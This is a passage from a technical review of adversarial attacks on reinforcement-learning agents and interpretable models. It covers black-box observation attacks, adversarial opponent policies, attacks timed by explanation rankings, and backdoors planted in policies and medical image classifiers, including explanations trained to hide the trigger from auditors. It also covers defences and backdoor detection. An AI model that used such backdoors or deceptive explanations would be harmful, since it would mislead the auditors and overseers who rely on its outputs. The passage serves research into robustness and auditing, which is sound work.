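For the attacks without access, Huang and colleagues calculated the disturbance on a different network trained for the same game. In some tests, the attacker knew the target's architecture and training algorithm but not its random starting weights, and in others, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but even the least informed attacker lowered scores significantly in most games, especially with a larger ε. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no exact losses. All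 the attackers could train their own network on the game, but an attacker may not be able to do this if the target is a robot in a private factory.

The attacker's lack of knowledge about the target mattered much less when the attack could change a few pixels by a large amount. For most combinations of game and algorithm, disturbances calculated on a network trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those calculated on the target. One such disturbance, made for a DQN agent in Pong, added a false ball below the real one. These attacks may work so well across networks because every Pong agent has to respond to the ball, regardless of its network's internals.

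Recent work confirms that attacks without access are harder. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons: the substitute network makes decisions differently from the target, and disturbances fit the substitute too closely to work well on other networks. Other researchers have reduced what an attacker needs. In *SEBA* (2025), which attacks agents that take images as input, the attacker trains an estimate of the victim's Q-values and a model of the environment, so he can practise largely in simulation. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker sees what a team of agents observes but not their actions. The attacks work even though he therefore lacks the data to train a substitute by imitation.

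### Beating a victim by playing against it

An attacker can also do without a substitute network. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of themselves. The attacker controlled the opponent's body and could see the victim's actions, but not its weights or anything else its network computed. Because the victim had stopped learning, the attacker could treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for an opponent that beat it. The search took 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 3% of the victims' training.

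In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Against one runner, an ordinary blocker won 47% of games and an adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner reacted so badly that it failed to cross the line. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the runner's failure, because a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of games.

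Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's reported position at a typical starting value. The runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%.

This trade-off also applies to readable policies with only a few features. Leaving out a feature stops an attacker from exploiting it, however much they know about the policy, but it also stops the agent from using it. Delfosse and colleagues could remove the enemy from their Pong agent's features without lowering its ordinary score, but a runner that ignored the blocker would do worse at getting past it.

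The attack was less successful in Sumo Humans, a wrestling game in which the adversary loses if it falls over, so it can't lie down. One of three victims fell in 88% of games, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. Later researchers also got weaker results in You Shall Not Pass. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2019 method won about 60% of games, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports 51%. The original 86% came from the best of five training runs. A real attacker can also keep his best run, so an owner who tries the attack once and sees it fail has learned little about how vulnerable his policy is.

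Both groups also developed stronger attacks that do not need the victim's weights. Zheng and colleagues raised the win rate in You Shall Not Pass to 84% by rewarding the adversary for reaching situations its earlier versions had not explored. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the adversary's reward function and revise it after each round of training. They also rewarded the adversary for interfering when a mistake would harm the victim most. Across three robot games and three driving tasks, their attack succeeded in 54% to 91% of episodes, compared with 27% to 68% for the 2019 method. However, the victims failed in 39% to 65% of episodes in a separate test without any disturbance, so the attack may not have caused all the failures.

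Keeping a policy secret offers some protection. If each game in You Shall Not Pass lasts at most 500 steps, 20 million steps of practice take at least 40,000 games, and an owner who lets outsiders play only through a server could notice or limit that many. An attacker with a copy of the policy can practise in private, but he can do so as easily with a network's weights as with a decision tree. Gleave and colleagues practised on victims whose weights were public, and they needed only the actions those weights produced.

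### A robustly trained agent under attack

Zheng and colleagues also used their method, IMAP, to attack the victim's observations directly. The attacker knows the true state and can shift each of the victim's inputs by a small amount, but does not know the victim's weights or training rewards. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to find shifts that make the victim fail. The attack has four versions, each with a different extra reward that encourages the attacker to try new things.

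The victims included simulated robots trained with the method of Liang and colleagues, which estimates the lowest return an attacker can force. The table shows average returns over 300 episodes, using whichever of the four IMAP versions did the most damage.

| Task | Training | No attack | Random noise | Earlier black-box attack | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 80 | 80 |
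| Hopper | Liang and colleagues | 3,616 | 3,633 | 1,850 | 1,646 |
| Walker | Ordinary PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,253 | 895 |
| Walker | Liang and colleagues | 4,156 | 4,244 | 2,871 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Liang and colleagues | 6,032 | 5,969 | 4,257 | 3,734 |

The IMAP attack reduced the returns of robustly trained robots by 54% in Hopper, 34% in Walker and 38% in HalfCheetah. According to the abstract, such reductions occurred in four tasks, but the results for robustly trained robots cover only these three. In Walker, the attack made the robot lean forward and fall, even though it had learned a low stance.

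Robust training still made a large difference, since the ordinary networks lost 80% to 100% of their return. Returns under attack varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,512 in the HalfCheetah result. In Hopper and Walker, IMAP was only slightly stronger than the earlier attack.

Testing a policy's robustness against random noise can't replace testing it against an attacker. Random noise hardly affected the robustly trained robots, but disturbances chosen by an attacker within the same limits reduced their return by a third or more.

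These attacks show that an owner can't rely on keeping a policy's weights secret to protect it. The methods need only the victim's actions, so an attacker could use them unchanged on a decision tree. All the victims were neural networks, however, so the results do not show whether readable policies would do better or worse.

### Why a gradient attack can fail on an easy target

A readable policy gives an attacker who has a copy of it an extra advantage, because if the policy is simple enough, the attacker can calculate exactly the smallest disturbance that will succeed.

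Consider the formula that *ReShap* gives for landing a spacecraft, and suppose a controller used it directly, changing its action whenever f crosses zero. If an attacker can shift each of the six continuous readings by up to ε, he can change f by at most

ε × (3.54 + 6.66 + 3.27 + 37.1 + 4.07 + 3.52) = 58.16ε

When f is 1, the attacker needs an ε of just over 0.017. He can see from the sign of each weight which way to shift the corresponding reading. The fast gradient sign method would produce the same disturbance, because the gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights. For a neural network, the gradient is only an approximation that becomes less accurate further from the current input.

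The same method finds no attack on a decision tree. A tree takes one action throughout each leaf, so a tiny change in a feature almost never changes the output. The gradient is therefore zero, so is its sign, and the attack leaves the observation unchanged. The tree keeps its full score however large the attacker's budget is, and would look perfectly robust in a table of results. Yet a two-pixel error in each position can reverse the decision of the one-sentence Pong policy.

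Huang and colleagues encountered this problem in their DQN agents. A tiny change in a pixel rarely changes which action has the highest Q-value. To calculate their disturbances, they therefore replaced the agent's choice with a softmax, which turns Q-values into probabilities:

p(a) = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all actions)

Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 2.0, "stay" has 1.9, and there are no other actions. The agent chooses "up" every time. A softmax over these values gives "up" a probability of 52.5% and "stay" 47.5%. These probabilities shift slightly whenever a pixel changes, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The agent itself still chose the action with the highest Q-value. When attacked through the softmax, the DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C and TRPO agents, even though a direct gradient attack would have had almost no gradient to use.

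If the policy is a decision tree, an attacker can search its leaves for the smallest disturbance that changes the agent's action. Bastani and colleagues use the same search to calculate ε, the size below which no disturbance to a given state can change the action. The search finds the nearest leaf with a different action, which also reveals the false readings that would cause that action. VIPER's Pong tree has 385 leaves and eight features, so measuring the distance to every leaf takes at most 385 × 8 = 3,080 simple comparisons per state, which is very little computation.

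Gradient masking occurs when a policy seems robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. To avoid being misled by it when comparing a tree with a network, researchers need to attack the tree by exact search or another method that works without gradients. The comparison can still favour the network, because exact search always finds the smallest disturbance that changes the tree's action, while an attack on the network may miss it. The network then looks more robust than it is.

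Exact search also helps the defender, who can run it before releasing the policy to learn where the policy is weakest. The owner of a large network often can't find this out. But the defender has to deal with every dangerous state, because an attacker needs only one. To determine which wrong actions reduce reward, either side also needs to know how the environment responds or has to learn it by trial, as IMAP does.

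The search works because a tree divides the possible observations into simple regions. It doesn't require anyone to read the tree, and it would work just as well if the tree's features had no meaningful names.

### Deceiving the object extractor

When an agent plays from images, an attacker who can change pixels may not need to search the tree, because he can try to cause errors in the object extractor instead.

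Suppose the ball is 12 pixels above the paddle, and the attacker draws a false ball 12 pixels below the paddle, much like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment. If the extractor outputs the false ball's position, the vertical distance becomes −12 and the tree moves the paddle down. An auditor who reads the tree will find no fault in it, because it worked as designed on a wrong input.

The named features would make the attack easier to diagnose afterwards, though they would not prevent it. If the agent keeps a record of them, an investigator can compare the ball reported by the extractor with the recorded screen and see that the extractor was wrong. A network that goes straight from pixels to actions leaves no such record.

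How much a robust tree helps depends on the extractor. Let L be the largest factor by which the extractor can magnify a change in the image. Then

size of the pixel change ≥ size of the feature change / L

If an attacker has to shift the ball's reported position by 12 pixels and the extractor's Lipschitz constant L is 10, the total change in the image must be at least 1.2. If L is 10,000, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.0012, which is practically no protection. The extractor may therefore need its own robust training.

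Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents with noisy object detection, but the results for the robustly trained robots show that random errors are much milder than errors an attacker chooses. The closest evidence on deliberate attacks comes from image classifiers, which label pictures rather than control an agent.

### Interpretable image models that mislead their readers

Some image classifiers are designed to explain their decisions by pointing to prototypes, which are patches of training pictures that resemble parts of the new picture. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took three of these classifiers that recognise bird species and replaced the bird prototypes with patches from pictures of cars. After some further training, the classifiers explained a bird's eye by its similarity to a headlight, and their scores had fallen from 87.2% to 85.7%, from 86.1% to 83.6%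 and from 84.5% to 77.8%.

Two of the three networks lost less than three percentage points, so their performance evidently did not depend on prototypes that made sense to people. This matters for the audit claim because a model can be accurate and have familiar-looking explanations even when its decisions don't depend on the parts people recognise.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in networks that examine skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small pattern in a corner of the image changed the diagnosis in about 85% of cases. They trained one version so that its explanation would not point to the pattern, and another so that its explanation would show misleading evidence for the false diagnosis. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to five percentage points. The attacker had full access to the model and could influence its training, which is much more than an observation attack requires.

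Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottlenecks to resist both attacks better. People label the concepts during training, so an attacker can't simply swap one concept for another, and a person can check a concept such as "curved beak" against the picture. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it does not cover changes to the input. For those, they cite a 2023 proposal by Sinha and colleagues to protect concept bottlenecks with adversarial training.

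Some other methods define a concept through example pictures, which an attacker can tamper with. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) slightly altered the examples and, without changing the classifier, made an explanation method report that corgis matter for recognising honeycombs.

### The claim about concept layers

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) argues that named concepts give attackers a new target, and proposes a defence called SPECTRA. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the disturbance required for a successful attack from 0.46 to over 4,200, but that figure can't mean what it seems to.

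The model recognises 15 bird species in two stages. A network estimates 312 concepts, such as the shape of the beak, each with a value between 0 and 1. A linear classifier then gives every species a score based on these values. To change the answer from species y to species t, an attacker has to move the concept values by at least

distance = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

where w_y and w_t are the two species' lists of weights and the double bars denote a list's length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. SPECTRA trains the model to make this distance larger.

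But 312 concept values between 0 and 1 can move a distance of at most √312, or about 17.7, even if every value changes from one extreme to the other, so no picture can produce a change of 4,200, with or without an attacker.

Attacks are still possible at the setting that produced this figure, because the model gives different answers for different pictures. It recognised 61.6% of the birds, whereas a model that always gave the same answer would be right about 7% of the time if the 15 species were equally common. The concept values of a correctly recognised bird and any picture that gets another answer are at most 17.7 apart, and the boundary between the two answers lies between them. An attacker who can change the concept values directly therefore never needs to change them by more than 17.7 to change a correct answer.

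The formula may explain the huge number. It divides by the difference between two species' weights, so training can increase the result by making those weights almost equal. If the difference is only 0.001 and one species is 4 points ahead because of a constant in its score, the distance is 4,000. No combination of concepts could reverse the order of the two species, but only because the model has practically stopped using the concepts to tell them apart. The fall in accuracy fits this explanation. At a still stronger setting, the reported distance exceeded 36 million and accuracy fell to 46.0%.

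According to the abstract, the defence also keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original 72.2%. That claim applies to a milder setting, where accuracy is 70.2% and the reported distance is 14.30. This distance is possible, but it is equivalent to completely switching about 204 of the 312 concepts.

Sridhar also claims that a larger distance between concept values guarantees that an attacker must change the pixels more. The bound with L does not support this, because it sets only a minimum pixel change, and a larger change in concepts can still take a smaller change in pixels. Suppose one concept changes by 10 for every unit of pixel change and another by 0.2. Moving the first concept by 2 takes 0.2 units of pixel change, while moving the second by 1 takes 5 units.

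The distances come from a formula applied to the concept values, not from attacks on images. Only two examples include altered images, one with a disturbance around an albatross's tail and the other around another albatross's breast. The undefended model misidentified both birds, and the defended model identified both correctly. There are no success rates for a larger set of images, so the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could produce the required concept changes by altering pixels.

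Neither Sridhar's study nor Baniecki and Biecek's concerns reinforcement learning. A bird classifier judges each picture separately, but an agent receives a new picture at every step, which could help either the defender or the attacker. An extractor that compares successive pictures could reject a ball that suddenly jumps 24 pixels, but an attacker could instead move the false ball smoothly over many steps.

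## Using explanations to attack and repair opaque policies

A neural network policy has no rules to read, but several post-hoc methods can rank the steps of an episode by their effect on the outcome. Researchers have used these rankings both to make agents lose and to correct their mistakes, and the attacks have had much larger effects than the repairs.

### Ranking the moments of an episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, assume that they can see an agent's states, actions and rewards but nothing inside its network. For each game, they record more than 20,000 episodes and train a model to predict the results. The first part of the model combines a neural network with a statistical technique called a Gaussian process. It turns every step into a number, f, taking account of similar steps and similar episodes. The last part is a weighted sum:

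predicted result = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

If a game can end only in a win or a loss, the model converts such sums into probabilities. A step with a large weight counts for a lot. The same weights apply to every episode, so they rank positions in time, such as the 57th step, rather than situations. This can work because one agent's games tend to begin in similar ways. The model predicted the winner correctly in over 99% of test episodes in Pong, in You Shall Not Pass and in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between two simulated robots.

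Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for the moments when an agent could act at random without consequences. They train a second network, the mask, which receives the current state and either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a random one. Training minimises

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return. A bonus can encourage the mask to intervene often. The critical states are those in which the trained mask tends to leave the agent alone. Unlike EDGE, this method needs new games in the environment as well as recordings, but it ranks situations instead of step numbers.

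Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5% on average. But in five of these games, Cheng and colleagues set the bonus to zero, and a mask that never intervened would then have scored perfectly on this measure. The fidelity tests and the attacks are better evidence that the rankings are right.

To measure fidelity, Guo and colleagues take the steps that an explanation ranks highest and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to that run, substitute random actions for its duration and let the agent finish the game. In the form that Cheng and colleagues use, the score is

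log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of run / length of episode)

Suppose random actions during ten steps of a 200-step game turn a win into a loss. The change in reward is the largest possible, so the score is log 1 − log 0.05, or about 3.0. If it takes 40 steps of random actions to have the same effect, the score is 1.6.

For these methods, faithful explanations lead to effective attacks almost by definition, though the 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues treats the link as a paradox. Fidelity is the damage that random actions do at the marked steps, and the attack forces random actions at those steps. In EDGE's case, the attack also tests whether a ranking from recorded games applies to new ones.

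### Forcing random actions at critical steps

Guo and colleagues generated explanations for 2,000 games that the agent had won and used them to list the 30 steps that mattered most across all the games. They then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games of at most 200 steps each. Because the list consists of step numbers, an attacker could know when to interfere just by counting steps.

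The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate changed, averaged over three runs. The four other methods also rank steps by training a model to predict the result.

| Game | 30 steps chosen by EDGE | 30 steps chosen by the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65 | −20 to −30 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −35 | −29 to −34 |
| Kick and Defend | −43 | −7 to −41 |

Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a test with 30 randomly chosen steps. The losses therefore combine the effect of good timing with the effect of taking 30 random actions at any time. The weaker rankings help to separate the two. In Kick and Defend, the agent lost only 7 points when it acted randomly at the steps one method chose, so timing mattered. In You Shall Not Pass, the losses were similar under all five rankings, which suggests that a running robot may stumble whenever it acts randomly often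 enough.

The supplement to *EDGE* comes closest to the missing test. It compares EDGE with a simpler rule that Lin and colleagues used in 2017, which is to interfere when the agent most strongly prefers its best action to its worst. In Pong, with interference at 30 steps, the agent lost 62 points under the simpler rule and 65 under EDGE. With ten steps, it lost 50 under the simpler rule and 62 under EDGE. The simpler rule requires the network's action probabilities, while EDGE does not. An attacker who has those probabilities gains little from EDGE in Pong unless he can interfere only a few times.

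Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack with their own ranking, with EDGE and with two methods based on the agent's estimates of future reward. They varied the share of steps at which the agent had to act at random. In the table below, Breakthrough is a board game and DouDizhu is a three-player card game.

| Game | StateMask, 10% of steps | Other methods, 10% | StateMask, 30% of steps | Other methods, 30% |
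|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −85 | 0 to −63 | −87 | −63 to −71 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −36 | −3 to −29 | −62 | −12 to −62 |
| Kick and Defend | −28 | −10 to −28 | −74 | −37 to −74 |
| StarCraft II | −83 | −70 to −77 | −97 | −97 |
| Breakthrough | −89 | −7 to −19 | −98 | −26 to −43 |
| DouDizhu | −30 | 0 to −25 | −35 | −11 to −33 |

These results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen steps, but they show that timing can matter a lot. In Pong, attacking the 10% of steps picked by one of the other methods did almost no damage, while attacking those picked by StateMask eliminated nearly all the agent's wins. In StarCraft II, the timing hardly mattered. Attacking 30% of steps lowered the win rate by 97 points whichever method picked them.

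EDGE did much worse in You Shall Not Pass here than in its own paper. The runner lost 7 points when it acted randomly at 20% of the steps, whereas in the EDGE paper it lost 35 points when it acted randomly at 30 steps. Both teams took the runner from the same public collection, so the size of the loss seems to depend on details of the set-up.

All these attacks assume that the attacker can overwrite the agent's actions. Such an attacker already controls the agent, and the explanation only lets them interfere less often, which may make them harder to notice. A loss under this kind of attack also does not reveal a fault in the policy, because even a perfect policy can fail when random actions replace its own at critical moments.

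A more realistic attacker would use the explanation to choose when to disturb the agent's observations or to train an opponent. Guo and colleagues leave the first approach to future work. Wu, Guo and colleagues took the second in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using an explanation technique to guide the training of an adversarial policy. They report that this policy exploited victims' weaknesses much better than the leading earlier method. The success of such an opponent shows that the victim responds badly to something it can meet in a game.

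### A table of better actions

Guo and colleagues repaired an agent using games it had lost. They replayed each game ten times up to the critical moment and tried random actions at the five most important consecutive steps. When a replay ended in a win, they stored the states and the random actions in a look-up table. The patched agent checks the table at every step. If the current state is there, it takes the stored action. Otherwise, it follows its network.

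Over 500 games, the patch raised the win rate by 2.8 points in Pong, 2.9 in You Shall Not Pass and 1.2 in Kick and Defend. Chance alone can move a win rate near 50% by about two points from one set of 500 games to the next. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance unless the games before and after the patch begin from the same positions.

In 14% of Pong games, the original agent reached a state stored in the table and went on to lose. Correcting all of these losses would have raised the win rate by 14 percentage points. The actual gain was about a fifth of that, so the stored actions either failed to prevent most of these losses or turned some wins into losses.

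Both probably happened. A stored action has led to a win once, which is weak evidence that it is a good action. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of winning from some position whatever it does during the five steps. The chance of at least one win in ten replays is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

so the table will often contain actions that did nothing to cause the win. The same state can also occur in games that the agent would have won. When the steps came from some of the weaker rankings, the patched Pong agent won fewer games than before, by up to 3.7 points.

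Making the table larger had mixed effects. With 20 replays per lost game, the gain in Pong rose to 4.8 points, but with 30 it fell to 0.8. Guo and colleagues explain that new errors began to outweigh the corrections. Following the table only 14% of the time reduced the harm from the bad tables, but it also cut EDGE's gain in Pong to 1.3 points.

Training the network to imitate the stored actions barely worked, because the network often lost existing skills. A table leaves the network unchanged, but when Cheng and colleagues applied the same patching method to the two robot games, using four different rankings, it added nothing in Kick and Defend and at most 0.75 points in You Shall Not Pass.

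### Hiding the opponent at critical moments

Guo and colleagues also used EDGE to defend a runner in You Shall Not Pass against an adversarial blocker that deliberately falls to the ground. In games the runner lost, the highest-ranked steps were those in which the blocker behaved strangely, and these steps mattered less in games the runner won. They concluded that the sight of the blocker was distracting the runner, so they hid the blocker from it at those steps.

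The runner's win rate against this blocker rose by 35 points. Hiding the blocker at steps chosen by the four other methods raised it by 9 to 25 points, so the choice of steps mattered here too.

Gleave and colleagues' runner did worse against an ordinary blocker when they hid the blocker throughout the game. Hiding it only at critical moments might reduce this drop in performance, since the runner could still see the blocker the rest of the time. The reported results for this selective hiding cover only games against the adversary, so they do not show whether it helps against an ordinary blocker.

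The test of the defence also used an opponent that had not trained against it. If the runner cannot see the blocker at known steps, a new blocker could learn to fall at other times, or to get up and block during those steps. A test with an adaptive attack would retrain the blocker against the partly blind runner and measure the win rate again.

### Why the attack is easier than the repair

In Pong, an attack that Guo and colleagues based on EDGE's ranking lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, while a repair based on the ranking raised it by less than three. The starting win rate explains part of this difference, since an agent that wins 90% of its games can lose 90 points but gain only ten.

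The StateMask experiments allow a fairer comparison of attack and repair because the Pong agent's initial win rate is known, at about 90.6%. Attacking 10% of the steps lowered that rate by 84.9 percentage points, which eliminated 94% of the agent's wins. Retraining the agent to repair it raised the initial rate by 1.9 points, which eliminated about 20% of its losses. The attack is still far more effective, but the gap is smaller in these relative terms than in percentage points.

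An attacker can use a ranking directly because many actions at a critical step will do harm. The owner needs one of the few actions that help, and the ranking does not identify them. Six possible actions at each of five steps give 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences. Ten random replays cover very few of these, even if several actions have the same effect.

The critical step may also come too late for a repair. In a Pong game that the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues observe that the agent was already out of position by then. A repair would need to correct the mistake that put it there, which may have happened many steps earlier.

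An attacker also doesn't have to worry about damaging the rest of the policy. The owner has to make sure that the agent still wins every game it already wins, including those that pass through the same states. This part of the asymmetry also applies to readable policies, but the owner of a readable policy can see which states a correction will affect.

### Replacing risky actions

An owner who has a second policy ready to supply better actions doesn't need to search for one at every critical step. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It trains one estimate of a fixed policy's expected return and another, Q_risk, of the expected future cost of breaking a safety constraint, with later costs counting for less.

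Another way to explain a policy is to group similar states and draw the policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states, each arrow is an action with its probability, and labels show the average return and risk. A developer can see from the graph where the agent is in most danger.

The attack forces the agent to take harmful actions in the riskiest groups of states. These actions come from an adversarial policy trained to cause collisions, whereas EDGE uses random actions. Attacking in half of the risky states reduced the agent's safety by about 72%, where safety is the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely.

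The repair is a shield, a rule that checks each action before the agent carries it out:

if Q_risk(s, a) > threshold, use the safety policy's action instead

The original network stays as it is. Shefin and colleagues repeated the attack against two agents with different safety policies and a third that had learned the task and its safety constraints together. The attack had the least effect on the agent whose safety policy came from an earlier method called AdvExRL.

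That comparison favours AdvExRL. Its safety policy had learned to act as differently as possible from an adversarial policy, and the adversarial policy in the attack came from the same earlier work. The test therefore shows that the shield works against the kind of attack it was designed to stop. The test also assumes that the attacker can change the proposed action but can't tamper with the shield.

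The shield depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates. Shefin and colleagues say that the graphs estimate risk with an error below 33.5%, but the errors they report range from 33.2% to 62.8% and are below 33.5% for only one of five agents. The graphs predicted 63% of the original agent's actions when it was not under attack, and 32% to 34% of the actions of the three safer agents. A developer who relies on a graph to check a repair would often expect the wrong action.

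### Whether people find the faults

In most of these experiments, a program used the ranking and no person had to understand it. The studies with people give only limited evidence that such explanations help auditors. The supplement to *EDGE* describes a study in which 30 people watched two agents play You Shall Not Pass. One agent had trained well, and the other had adapted too closely to a single opponent. With EDGE's explanations, 11 of 15 people identified the better agent, compared with 10 of 15 with heat maps of individual actions. When asked which method better explained why an agent had won or lost, 21 of the 30 chose EDGE.

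Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which explanation best matched their intuition. Most chose StateMask, 71% for a strong agent and 59% for a weaker one. Agreement with intuition is a doubtful standard for an audit, since the heat maps of Pong agents also looked sensible while the agents were following the wrong paddle.

Shefin and colleagues asked 270 participants why an agent had chosen its actions and whether it would succeed. For agents under attack without a shield, people answered 60% of the questions correctly whether they saw the full xSRL graph or an older graph without risk estimates. Most participants could also say which of two agents was safer, but they may not have needed an explanation, because they had watched videos in which one agent failed under attack and the other succeeded.

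### Retraining from critical moments

Cheng and colleagues replaced the look-up table with further training. They replayed recorded games up to the start of the most critical steps and let the agent practise from there to the end. This gives the agent more experience of the moments that decide games, but it must find the better actions through training rather than a random search.

Win rates rose by 1.9 points in Pong, 2.4 in both You Shall Not Pass and Connect 4, 1.4 in Kick and Defend, and 0.5 in DouDizhu. When other methods chose the starting positions, the gains were between 0 and 2 points. The comparison does not include an agent that trained for equally long from ordinary starting positions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.

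Agents that practise only at critical moments can overfit, meaning that they become too specialised in those situations, according to the 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues. To avoid this, RICE, a 2024 method, mixes critical states with ordinary starting positions and encourages the agent to explore. The survey also describes a method by Liu and Zhu (2025) that learns how to use explanations to adjust the reward. Liu and Zhu prove that their method reaches the best possible solution of the problem as they define it, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots.

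People can also supply the better actions. In a 2022 method by Van Waveren and colleagues, a non-expert can specify what the agent should have done before a failure and what it should never do in that situation, and the agent then retrains. This provides the alternatives that a ranking lacks, but people have to find the critical steps and think of better actions, which is hard when there are many possible actions. These methods are mainly meant to improve performance, and an agent that scores higher in ordinary play may not resist attacks any better.

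### How to check a repair

An owner can edit a rule, remove a feature, add exceptions or retrain the policy. Each kind of repair calls for different checks.

| Repair | Is the fault gone? | Did anything else break? | Can a new attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a rule | Prove the property, or replay the states that used to fail | Find every state where the old and new rules differ, then play ordinary games | Search the new policy exactly for the smallest harmful change |
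| Removing a feature | Vary the removed quantity and check that the actions stay the same | Play games in which the feature used to help | Attack through the remaining features and the object extractor |
| Adding exceptions | Replay lost games under slightly different conditions | Count the games that the agent used to win and now loses | Stop an exception from applying, or make it apply where it does harm |
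| Retraining | Test many variants of the old failure | Repeat all earlier tests, because any action may have changed | Train a new attacker against the new policy |

Of the possible repairs, editing a rule leaves the least to check. When Bastani and colleagues added a node to their toy Pong tree, the new tree could choose a different action only in the region the node covered. But a different action leads to different later states, so they verified the whole game again.

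A policy that never receives a feature cannot depend on it directly, so there is no need to test for that dependence. Delfosse and colleagues excluded the enemy's paddle from their Pong agent's inputs, but they had to train a new agent to do so, and its remaining rules needed checking too. The owner of a network can blank out an input without retraining, as Guo and colleagues did with the blocker, but the network then has to act on observations unlike those it was trained on.

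Exceptions leave the original policy intact, and the owner can list every time they apply. But the total score may hide their side effects. Suppose an exception applies in 10% of games, half of which the agent would have lost. If it turns 60% of those losses into wins and 20% of the wins into losses, the agent gains three wins per hundred games and loses one. The win rate rises by two percentage points, and only a game-by-game comparison shows the new loss.

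An observation attack could also exploit EDGE's look-up table. In games with continuous states, the agent uses a stored action only if the differences between the current state and the stored one sum to less than 0.0001 across all features. In You Shall Not Pass, shifting just one of a state's 380 features by 0.0002 prevents the match, and the agent goes back to its original mistake. A shield covers many more states, but an attacker who can alter the observations might lower the estimated risk below the threshold. Testing either repair with the old attack alone would miss these possibilities.

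Retraining can correct faults that nobody knows how to describe, but it requires the most extensive checks. If a retrained agent wins all 500 test games, its true failure rate may still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker can search for those failures. In Go, programs learned to beat the attacks they had trained on but then lost to newly trained ones. The repairs based on EDGE and StateMask were tested by win rate in ordinary play, and xSRL's main test repeats the original attack. None of these three tests used an attacker trained against the repaired agent.

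## Detecting backdoors planted in a policy

The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle had its fault in every game it played. A backdoor is harder to find because the attacker has chosen a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. A backdoored policy is in effect two policies in one:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, π_win(s) otherwise

An auditor who runs ordinary tests sees only π_win. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained one clean and one backdoored agent to cross a grid containing lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both succeeded about 95% of the time. In the attack study *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a backdoored CartPole agent balanced its pole for an average of 495 steps without the trigger but only about 10 with it.

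More testing of the same kind hardly helps. If the trigger appears by chance in one episode in a million, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if it did, the auditor might not notice, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails in about 50 of those episodes, and one more failure would not stand out.

To find a backdoor, an owner can read the policy before using it, search for a trigger by experimenting with the agent, or monitor the agent while it runs. Researchers have mostly worked on searching and monitoring, because their agents are neural networks that nobody can read.

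### Searching for a trigger

In two-player games, the trigger can be a short sequence of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for such sequences by training an opponent to make the agent fail. The auditor must be able to run the agent and see its rewards, but does not need its weights.

The opponent acts for 10 steps in games between humanoid robots, or 40 steps in a game between four-legged ones. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the agent's rewards. In the humanoid games, the opponent has found a possible trigger if the agent falls over. In the four-legged game, the agent's losses have to exceed a threshold. To set it, the program first runs the agent 500 times against an opponent that does nothing, and records the total loss R each time:

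T = median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × median(|R − median(R)|)

If the median loss is 20 and the median distance from it is 5, for example, T is about 50.

Making the opponent stand still probably helps to distinguish backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat agents with no backdoor, but those opponents could interfere for the whole game. Once the interference stops, an agent without a backdoor may recover, whereas an agent whose backdoor has been triggered keeps failing.

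Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four games. They repeated its search for a trigger from 500 random starting conditions and counted an agent as backdoored if any search found one. PolicyCleanse identified all 200 backdoored agents and raised no false alarms on the 200 clean ones, so the true false-alarm rate for agents like these is probably below 1.5%.

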